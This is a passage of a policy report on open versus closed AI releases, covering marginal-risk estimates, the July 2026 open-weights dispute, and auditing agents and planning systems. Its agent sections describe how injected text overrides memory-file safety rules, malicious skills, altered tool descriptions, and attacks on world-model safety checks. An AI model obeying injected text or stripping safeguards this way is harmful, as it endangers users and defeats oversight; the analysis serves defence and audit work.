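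A company can also withdraw access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A contract could limit the grounds for withdrawing access and send disputes to an independent mediator. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would make withdrawal embarrassing, but a voluntary agreement still expires, and the company can decline to renew it.

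None of these remedies lets many people repeat the work. Several teams can check one another, and the Forum wants them to report where they disagree. But OpenAI chose only four organisations, far fewer than the number of people who can download an open-weight model. Some of the most useful discoveries about AI systems have come from people nobody appointed, such as Simon Willison, who noticed Grok looking up Musk's opinions.

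Controlled access works best for auditing what a developer can't reasonably publish, including customer logs, hazardous test questions and unreleased models. It is better than open weights for finding out whether managers ignored a warning, because weights contain no record of that. A second team can also use it to replicate M's 70% score, if they get the test materials and enough time.

Controlled access can't support research that anyone is free to continue. If a university group invents a better lie detector in 2029, it will need model M's weights to test it, but the evaluators' accounts will have closed by then. The Forum describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider research access, and Transluce describes its own pilot in much the same way.

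## Deciding what to release

M's developer can publish the weights, share them only with chosen evaluators or keep them on its own servers, and it has similar options for the training data, code and test questions. The decision usually starts with marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other means already make possible. If criminals can already do the same damage with a free model, publishing M adds little risk. The estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on what the developer compares M with.

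### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for estimating how much open weights add to the risk of misuse. Basdevant and colleagues list its six steps, which M's developer could apply to an attack on hospitals:

1. Specify the threat. A criminal group with some programming skill uses M to find flaws in hospital software, then shuts down a regional hospital network for ransom.
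2. Estimate the risk without open models. Criminals already attack hospitals with ordinary hacking tools.
3. Examine existing defences, such as backups, security updates and police work.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. The developer could give M to one group of testers and the best existing tools to another, then compare how many break into a practice network.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. A hospital that installs updates within a day is safer than one with scanners nobody can update.
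6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how closely the practice network resembles a real one.

People who disagree about open models have often addressed different steps. One researcher may show that M explains an attack well, while another shows that good backups would defeat the attack, and both can be right. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was not enough to measure the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss have since covered the first and fourth steps fairly well, because OpenAI specified an attacker and compared the model with others. The results are mostly test scores, which can't show how well real defences would hold.

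A recent experiment with GLM-5.3 shows why the fourth and fifth steps matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report on security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. To find out how much GLM-5.3 added, a researcher would also need to know what older open-weight models could do with the same fixes. A browser maker can defend against such exploits by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but hospitals with old equipment have no such easy remedy.

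### A worked example

Suppose a successful attack on the hospital network would cost $2 billion. The developer estimates a 4% chance of one in the next year if it keeps M's weights private and 5% if it publishes them. It also expects someone else to publish an equally capable model in six months, after which its own decision no longer makes a difference. The added expected loss is:

(0.05 − 0.04) × $2 billion × 6/12 = $10 million

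All these numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the baseline.

| What the developer assumes about the world without its release | Yearly chance without release | Months until an equal open model | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have only search engines and textbooks | 1% | 24 | $160 million |
| Attackers also have today's other models | 4% | 24 | $40 million |
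| The same, but a rival will soon publish an equal model | 4% | 6 | $10 million |
| An equal open model is already available | 5% | 0 | $0 |

The first row attributes risk to M that other models already create, so it is a poor baseline for a decision made today. The last row may understate the risk that M adds if the "equal" model is harder to run or has safeguards that attackers can't easily remove. The probabilities are also very uncertain. If the chance of an attack with M's weights public were 7% instead of 5%, the $10 million in the third row would become $30 million.

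The developer also has to count the benefits of open weights over the same period as the losses. Say M would save hospitals and security firms $30 million a year compared with the models they already have. Over six months that is $15 million, more than the added loss of $10 million. Over 24 months the benefit would be $60 million and the loss $40 million. If someone else will release it anyway, both the benefit and the added loss are smaller, so that alone does not favour release.

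A delay can still help defenders if they use the time well. If hospitals need six months to repair the flaws that M can find, and the rival's model arrives after they finish, that model will do much less damage.

Each developer may also treat the others' releases as inevitable. Two companies might both have a model like M, with no third company likely to match them for two years. If each expects the other to publish next month, each calculates that its own release adds only one month of risk, or about $1.7 million. If both waited the full two years, they would avoid $40 million in expected losses, though they would also give up the benefits of release. Both calculations are correct, but they leave out what the companies could achieve by agreeing to wait.

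### When small increases add up

Wallace and colleagues recommended assessing absolute risk as well, because releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together raise the total to an unacceptable level. In the hospital example, ten releases that each add half a percentage point would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 4% to 9% and the expected yearly loss from $80 million to $180 million.

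Defenders of the method can reply that the total won't necessarily rise like this, because hospitals improve their defences between releases. The third and fifth steps are meant to account for that. If better backups and faster updates lower the chance by half a percentage point each time, it stays at 4%. But the developer has to show that this has happened, and many hospitals can't keep up with a new model every few months.

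A better reply is to keep the baseline fixed. A regulator could measure every release against the risk in January 2026 and cap the total increase at 6%. Without improved defences, the fifth release would exceed the cap. The cap would have to apply to all developers, because stopping one company's fifth model achieves little if another company releases an equivalent one a month later. Tse and colleagues suggest a looser approach, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release.

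Marginal risk is therefore most useful to a single company deciding what to release, because it measures how much risk its release would add. A government also needs to know how large the total risk has become.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If a company keeps a leading model closed, the time until an equal open model appears is roughly the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

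The lag differs between skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model it had tested, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Open models were also about seven months behind at working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

In its own cyber tests in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

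The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The longer lag comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and a model may get stuck because it plans badly rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders.

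AISI warns that its results don't apply to other capabilities, so a developer shouldn't use the cyber lag to estimate when an open model will match M in biology. The results also don't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 has since overtaken GLM-5.2 on hacking, according to The Decoder, but still trails the leading closed models.

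A lag measured in months also leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the open model, without a provider monitoring them. Legitimate users get the same saving. An older closed model with the same test score is therefore a poor proxy for an open one in the second step of the framework.

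AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models mainly as time for defenders to prepare. If a leading closed model can find a new kind of flaw today, defenders may have only a few months before an open-weight model can do the same without comparable safeguards. If a company immediately releases the weights of its leading model, defenders lose that time.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

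The framework that the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, uses marginal risk as one part of a broader judgement. It covers only open-weight models close to the frontier. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- the deployment environment, which includes where people will use the model and what oversight exists there;
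- the threat source, or who might cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as the developer;
- the enabling capability, which for open weights means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by fine-tuning it;
- societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone can modify an open-weight model and use it in any setting. So a level of hacking skill that is acceptable behind M's filters may be too high for a model whose weights are published.

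The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, where the risk is acceptable even for versions someone has modified to do harm, the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and safety practices. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages, for example by offering an API while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend or postpone the release.

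Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to security partners for testing, then through an API, and finally by publishing the weights. Publishing the weights last carries the same risk as publishing them immediately unless someone uses the delay to reduce that risk. Z.ai's delay was two weeks, which is very short compared with the four to seven months that AISI measured.

The framework gives no formula for combining the dimensions and calls for a "holistic judgment". This avoids false precision, but two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer eager to publish can favour the green zone. Z.ai also helped write the rules it would use to judge its own models.

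Resilience is particularly hard to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. But people in every country can download published weights, so a developer can't limit a model to the places where it would be acceptable, such as those where companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. It would be safer to judge the release by the least prepared countries where it could do serious harm.

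### Deciding one component at a time

The framework mostly concerns weights. The law article *Unbundling AI Openness* argues for deciding component by component instead of choosing between an open and a closed model. If M's developer judges the weights too dangerous to publish, it can still release the inference settings, the system prompt, the harness and the scores for each question. Someone could then replicate the 70% score through an API. Withholding these components along with the weights would prevent that replication without making anyone safer.

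The same reasoning can favour withholding part of an otherwise open release. A developer might publish M's weights and most of its training data but withhold patient records and hazardous test questions.

Releasing one component also affects the risk of releasing another. For example, releasing either M's weights or the hazardous papers filtered out of its training data might add little risk, but releasing both would give an attacker a capable model and the material to teach it what it lacks. The developer therefore has to assess each component separately, and then what someone could do with all of them.

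### The July 2026 letter and the replies

This question became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the Chinese model Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models through distillation.

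On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 as of 3 August, including Google and OpenAI.

The letter argues that open weights let schools, hospitals and small companies use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one provider. It acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It responds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and repair more flaws than a few companies working in secret. It also warns that a small number of closed models would create single points of failure.

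Hugging Face's experience in July supports the letter's point about defenders, and researchers have learned a great deal from open weights. The letter's comparison of AI to open-source software is less convincing, because someone misusing an open model has no reason to install a patch. The letter doesn't commit its signatories to publish anything, and several of them keep their best models closed.

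Anthropic did not sign. In a reply on its website, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. He proposed tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

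Amodei agreed with the letter about access and customers' control, but doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where defenders can often repair a flaw within days. Both sides may be right about the field they chose, which is a good reason to assess each threat separately.

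Mandatory tests would provide evidence for the fourth step, but someone would still have to choose the threshold, and the same score may justify releasing a closed model but withholding an open one. Amodei also accepts that the tests would need to be global, with China taking part, to be effective.

Commentators pointed out that both sides had money at stake. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* explains that Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported his warning two days before the letter, when OpenAI was still on the other side. The Next Web noted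 that Anthropic also had a grievance, because the White House had accused Kimi K3's developer of distilling Claude Fable, but added that this didn't make the safety argument wrong. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits and considered the worry reasonable.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade with leading AI companies. They would get the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese models and still be safe to publish.

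### How the rules treat open components

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on open releases. Article 53 normally requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and to inform companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer can qualify without publishing the training data or code, but must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. A licence that excludes some commercial users, like the one for Meta's Llama models, probably doesn't qualify.

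This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of these models have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the licence is open. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

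The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that many well-known open-weight models took fewer, including Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10^24). The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but the presumption may miss one that became capable with less compute, for example through distillation.

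A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, but it doesn't extend to banned practices, high-risk uses or the Act's transparency duties. A pharmacy with a fully open chatbot would still have to tell customers they are talking to a machine.

American policy relies on voluntary measures. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 imposes no licensing or approval requirement for new models. The order calls for a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

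The administration showed that framework to AI companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would leave out open models. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives more detail in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing unnamed people quoted in the American press. They said the tests were for closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models might have to undergo them later if they made a breakthrough. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check how it defines either group.

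The exemption probably makes little difference while American open-weight models are well behind the closed ones. If one caught up, the government would have more reason to test it before release than to test a closed model, because the developer could not withdraw it afterwards.

In November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had long been "strong support" for open-weight models. But the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company by then. Disclosure might make businesses less dependent on Chinese models, but it would not prevent misuse, because criminal groups would not disclose which models they use.

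China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance that directly addresses open models. Tse and colleagues summarise it as saying that developers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people who download a model about its risks and their own security responsibilities. These recommendations mostly affect the licence and documentation released with the weights, and a malicious user can ignore both.

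## Agents, systems that keep learning and objective-driven designs

Most rules on open releases treat the weights as the most important component, but in some systems the weights determine much less of the behaviour, because a memory file, a nightly update or a single number in a planning formula can also change what the system does. Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are already widely used, so there is evidence on how to check them. Models that keep changing their weights after release, and systems that plan towards a stated objective, are mostly still research, so claims about how to check them are largely projections.

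### The parts of an agent

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. Suppose the pharmacy chain has M reorder its stock every morning. The harness gives M its instructions, its notes from earlier runs and a list of tools. M calls a tool, such as a search of a supplier's website. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text, and M chooses its next step. The loop continues until M signals that the order is finished or the loop reaches a step limit.

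Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define the system to study as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts in, and U the user or institution that gives it the job and the authority to do it. Someone with only the weights has the model but not the other three parts, and a change in any of the four can change the pharmacy's order.

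| Component | How it could change the order | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A new version of the search tool ranks suppliers differently | Versions, settings and the descriptions M reads |
| Websites | A supplier raises its prices overnight | Copies of the pages M saw |
| Permissions | M may draft an order but not pay for it | The list of permissions and any approvals given |
| Memory files | An old note advises against a supplier | A dated copy from the start of the run |
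| Other agents | A stock-counting agent reports too late | Every message, in order, and each agent's version |

Someone re-running yesterday's order needs all of this as it was yesterday. Recorded tool results help only until M makes a request it didn't make the first time, because the recording contains no result for that request. An evaluator can instead build imitation supplier sites and reset them after each attempt, though success there doesn't show that M can handle a real site that changes its layout. If the pharmacy runs out of insulin, an auditor needs the memory files and permissions from that morning, since the cause may be a note M wrote months earlier.

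The software that runs these practice environments is another component that can be open or closed. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Orchard* that when it is closed, others can't independently reproduce the training or evaluations that depend on it. They released their own version and estimate that using it to run 128 isolated practice computers for 240 hours costs $3,362, less than half the price of two commercial services. An outside group could probably afford to repeat an evaluation at that price.

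### What replication can mean for an agent

Suppose two runs of M start under identical conditions and have a 1% chance of diverging at each step. The chance that they are still identical after 200 steps is 0.99^200, or about 13%. About half of such pairs will have diverged by step 69. A checker who sees M take different actions from those in the developer's record therefore has no reason to suspect the developer.

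*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of three open-weight models on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The runs used two harnesses and two temperature settings, with ten repeats of each combination. Repeated runs of an agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. For a single combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

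A checker can still replicate the distribution of scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two laboratories' single-run scores has a 95% margin of about 4 points. If each laboratory averages ten runs, the margin falls to about 1.3 points, and run-to-run variation alone is unlikely to produce a two-point gap. Both harnesses in this experiment kept the full history of each run. Many agents summarise long histories instead, which may make their scores vary more.

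An average score can also hide how reliable an agent is. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The last figure matters most to a pharmacy that needs a correct order every morning. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found that an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score over three runs, but the Qwen model could not repeat its best result. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make.

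The checker also has to use the same harness. Devstral-2, another model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of the problems in one harness and 34.9% in the other. That gap is several times larger than the variation between runs.

Repeating a run doesn't show why an agent chose a particular action. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose changing one thing at a time, for example by inserting an error into a tool's output, and observing how the rest of the run changes. A tester could raise one supplier's price and see whether M switches to another. They have not yet tried their method on real agents, but it seems well suited to systems that rarely do the same thing twice.

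### OpenClaw and its memory files

OpenClaw is an open-source agent harness that people run on their own computers. It came out in November 2025 and became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within months. An OpenClaw agent can read files, send email, run commands, install extensions and change its own code.

Much of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is stored in ordinary text files. According to OpenClaw's *agent workspace*, AGENTS.md contains operating instructions that the software loads at the start of every session, and SOUL.md sets the agent's persona and tone. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* also lists USER.md, for facts the agent learns about its user, and MEMORY.md, for long-term notes condensed from daily ones. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that install the tools they need, fix bugs and write down what they learn.

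Two people can therefore install the same version of OpenClaw with the same model and have quite different agents a month later. The published code and weights are not enough to re-run either one.

An auditor can examine memory files much more easily than weights. She can read them, compare them with earlier copies, delete a suspicious line and see whether the agent behaves differently. But the agent won't necessarily follow a rule in a file. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues explain in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) that these files only guide the model, and that text it reads later can override their safety instructions.

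The files also accumulate quickly. In *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, Alzahrani (2026), a physician and researcher, documented his own OpenClaw set-up over 115 days. By the end it had 502 memory-related files, 57 files describing reusable procedures and 17 folders for agents with different roles. He could not release the raw conversations and project logs because they included private material and collaborators' unpublished work, but he planned to publish a list of events with identifying details removed. He designed the system, used it and analysed the results himself, so outsiders have to trust much of his account.

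OpenClaw makes its daily memory files private by default, and its documentation warns that generated memory can contain sensitive information. This default is sensible and doesn't have to prevent evaluation, because a developer can publish an invented set of memory files for every tester to start from. For audits, the owner can keep dated copies of the real files and deposit a hash of each with someone else.

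When several agents work together, separate logs of each agent may not be enough to explain an outcome. A developer interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build such systems, said the order of interactions between agents was really important for working out why something had happened. For example, if a pharmacy's purchasing agent placed its order a minute before the stock-counting agent reported a shortage, both may have worked correctly on the information they had.

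### What agent developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They looked for eight items on safety and evaluation for each agent, 240 in total, and found nothing public for 135 of them. The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, where 66% of the items were missing, and smallest for chat assistants with tools, at 44%.

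The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about outside testing. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most of the others run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety reports, but testing a model alone can't show what happens when someone gives it a browser and permission to spend money.

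These figures measure disclosure rather than safety. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test the agents, so a company may have run careful tests without publishing the results. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), an earlier edition by Casper, Bailey and colleagues, also found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. The two editions chose agents by different rules, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

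Sometimes no single company could publish everything an auditor needs. HubSpot, for example, offers businesses a tool for building agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything businesses will do with the tool, and those businesses can't inspect the model. If the pharmacy built its ordering agent this way, an auditor might need records from the pharmacy, HubSpot and OpenAI.

A website's owner may not know that an agent has visited. Six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can confirm where they came from. An investigator could use the signature to find out whose records to ask for, though it doesn't show why the agent acted.

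Better disclosure could be partly automatic. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, argues that a disclosure standard should be machine-checkable and that outsiders should do the scoring. At the start of every run, a harness could list its tools, their versions and the hashes of its memory files. The pharmacy could publish this list without revealing the contents of the memory files.

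### Open harnesses and third-party extensions

Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had an open harness. Publishing a harness lets outsiders check how it enforces permissions and what it sends to the model. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents in this way. All four mixed trusted instructions with untrusted outside text, and several of their protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. Pirch and colleagues concluded that established methods from operating-system security could fix many of the weaknesses, though some features remained insecure by design.

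Attackers can read the same code. OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued security flaws by the time of that study, five of them critical. This doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than a closed agent, because flaws in a closed product may never become public. The users of a harness want its patches, unlike people who misuse open weights, so the usual argument for open-source software mostly applies.

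It applies less well to misuse, because a better harness can make a published model more capable. Peng and colleagues trained a model to act as a personal assistant and gave it three attempts at each task. It solved 59.6% of the tasks at least once with a basic harness and 73.9% with a stronger one. A developer that tests its weights with a weak harness before release may therefore underestimate what attackers will be able to do with them a few months later. This may have happened in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, where a better harness might have prevented some of the model's failures on long tasks.

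Third-party extensions seem more dangerous than the harness. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces offer over a million "skills" for OpenClaw-style agents, and that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. If 500 in a million were malicious, someone who installed 57 skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one. The real chance could be much higher or lower, because people don't choose at random, attackers advertise their skills, and VirusTotal may have missed some.

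Reading a skill before installing it is only a partial check. A skill describes how to do something, but the model decides which tools to call, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different circumstances. Some skills also include their own programs. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that an outside tool's description can change after someone has approved it. They reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering and found that research was weak on protecting memory from tampering and on withdrawing permissions.

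A marketplace could require each skill to list the permissions it needs, and the harness could refuse to run a version whose hash differs from the one the user approved. Both measures would work with an open harness. A user who deleted a malicious skill would still have to revoke its permissions and check the agent's memory for any notes it had left.

### Systems that keep learning after release

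Most current models stop learning when their developer finishes training them. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a snapshot of the world at the time of training. An agent with memory files can record new information in them, but its weights stay the same.

Researchers are also working on models whose weights continue to change. In test-time training, a model adjusts its weights while answering, based on the input. In continual fine-tuning, the operator regularly trains the model on new material, perhaps to adapt it to one user. In 2025 Bell and colleagues still called continual fine-tuning a niche research direction, so most claims about its consequences for openness are projections.

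Suppose the pharmacy updates M every night using the day's conversations, and the published weights are from 1 March. On 20 March the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, and an investigator arrives on 10 April. The published weights and the ones now in use both differ from those that gave the answer, so she needs a snapshot of the weights from 20 March. To find out why M changed, she also needs a record of the updates, including the data, its order, the training code and the settings.

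A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so a year of daily snapshots would fill about 51 terabytes. If the pharmacy kept the original weights fixed and updated only a separate 200-megabyte set, a year of daily snapshots of that set would take up 73 gigabytes. It could also save one full snapshot a month and repeat the later updates when someone needed the model from a particular day. But ordinary training isn't deterministic, so the rebuilt model might not give the same dangerous answer.

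Test scores would also go out of date. M may get 70% on 1 March and do worse a month later, because training on new material can make a model lose older skills (catastrophic forgetting). It could also become less likely to refuse harmful requests, as models sometimes do after fine-tuning on harmless data. The tester therefore has to repeat the evaluation, and should use a frozen copy of M each time. Otherwise M might learn from the 500 questions, which would contaminate her next test.

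If the system learned separately from each of 10,000 customers, there would be 10,000 versions of M, and one evaluation could not cover them all. A tester could evaluate a random sample of versions and report how widely their scores varied, but she could easily miss a rare version that had become dangerous.

The record of updates would be a serious privacy problem, because it would contain customers' questions about their illnesses. Some methods for preventing forgetting also keep old training examples and train on them again. If a customer asked for her data to be deleted, the pharmacy could remove her conversations from the record, but an investigator might then be unable to rebuild the model. The weights might still contain what M had learned from her, since unlearning is unreliable. Snapshots could also leak information, because someone could compare Monday's with Tuesday's to look for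 what M had learned in between.

The pharmacy could publish the dates and hashes of the snapshots, a general description of each update, and the latest test scores. It could show the snapshots and conversations only to investigators, and delete them after a fixed period. The public would know that M had changed and when, but would depend on the investigators to find out why.

### Objective-driven designs

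The "objective-based" systems that the Columbia Convening paper asked about resemble a design that one of its authors, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had set out in 2022. In this kind of system, software predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the action that best meets a stated objective. A delivery van that worked this way would need four main parts:

1. An encoder turns camera images and map data into an internal representation of the van's situation.
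2. A world model predicts how that representation will change if the van takes a particular action.
3. A cost function gives each predicted result a number, with lower numbers for better results.
4. A planner tries out possible routes in the world model and picks the one with the lowest cost.

LeCun's approach to the first two parts is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a JEPA model predicts a representation of what will happen instead of every detail. It can ignore leaves moving in the wind, which are hard to predict and don't affect the route. But if the encoder also leaves out a cyclist, the later parts can't take the cyclist into account. An auditor would therefore need access to the encoder to check what information it keeps.

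Suppose the van can take a route of 10 minutes with a 0.3 risk of damaging its load, or one of 14 minutes with a risk of 0.1. The cost function is:

cost = time + k × risk

The number k determines how much weight the planner gives to risk.

| k | Cost of the 10-minute route | Cost of the 14-minute route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| 30 | 19 | 17 | 14 minutes |

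The van's choice of route switches at k = 20, where 10 + 0.3k equals 14 + 0.1k, even though the weights in the encoder and the world model stay the same. Someone who had only those weights could not tell which route the van would take, so the developer would also have to publish the cost function, including the value of k.

A simple cost function would be much easier to audit than a language model's weights. At k = 20, the planner accepts one extra percentage point of risk to save 12 seconds, and a customer can object to that trade without knowing machine learning. Real cost functions may be harder to read. In LeCun's proposal, part of the cost is itself a trained network, whose weights would be as hard to interpret as any other network's.

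The planner's settings also affect which route it chooses. If the dangerous junction is eight minutes away and the planner looks only five minutes ahead, it will miss the risk. A planner may also test a random sample of routes. If one route in 50 is safe, a sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including a safe one, and a sample of 100 has an 87% chance. With a fixed time limit, a faster computer can test more routes, so the hardware could also affect the choice.

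With all four parts, a tester could find the cause of a bad decision. Suppose k is 15 and the true risk on the shorter route is 0.4, but the world model predicts 0.3. The planner chooses the shorter route because its cost is 14.5, compared with 15.5 for the longer one. With the correct risk, the shorter route would have a cost of 16 and the planner would choose the longer one. The error is in the world model's prediction, and debating the value of k would not correct it.

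There is still little evidence about complete systems of this kind. Imgrund and colleagues mention uses of JEPA for images, video and robot planning. Zhu and Cai count V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, among recent work whose evaluations are provisional and may not have been independently replicated.

World models are also appearing in ordinary language agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents models from Alibaba's Qwen team that predict, in text, what a computer will show after an agent's next action. Their design differs from LeCun's but creates a similar need for disclosure. The model's prompt describes the starting state of the simulated computer, such as its installed programs and free disk space. A download that succeeds with 41 gigabytes free may fail with two. An optional instruction can also make the model simulate a particular fault. To repeat a simulation, a tester needs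 the weights, the description of the starting state and any fault instruction.

Imgrund and colleagues studied what could go wrong if an agent used such predictions to decide whether a command was safe. In one example, the world model's prediction is correct only if a setting for the project's folder exists. The setting is missing on the real machine, so a harmless-looking clean-up command deletes system files. In some test categories, attackers could cause wrong predictions up to 95% of the time. A world model can't include every detail of every computer, so good average accuracy is weak evidence that it will work as a safeguard.

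If objective-driven systems become common, safeguards in the cost function may be very easy to remove. Removing a language model's refusals takes some fine-tuning, but anyone with the van's complete software could disable its safeguard by setting k to zero. A developer should therefore judge an open release by what the world model and planner could do with a malicious cost function.

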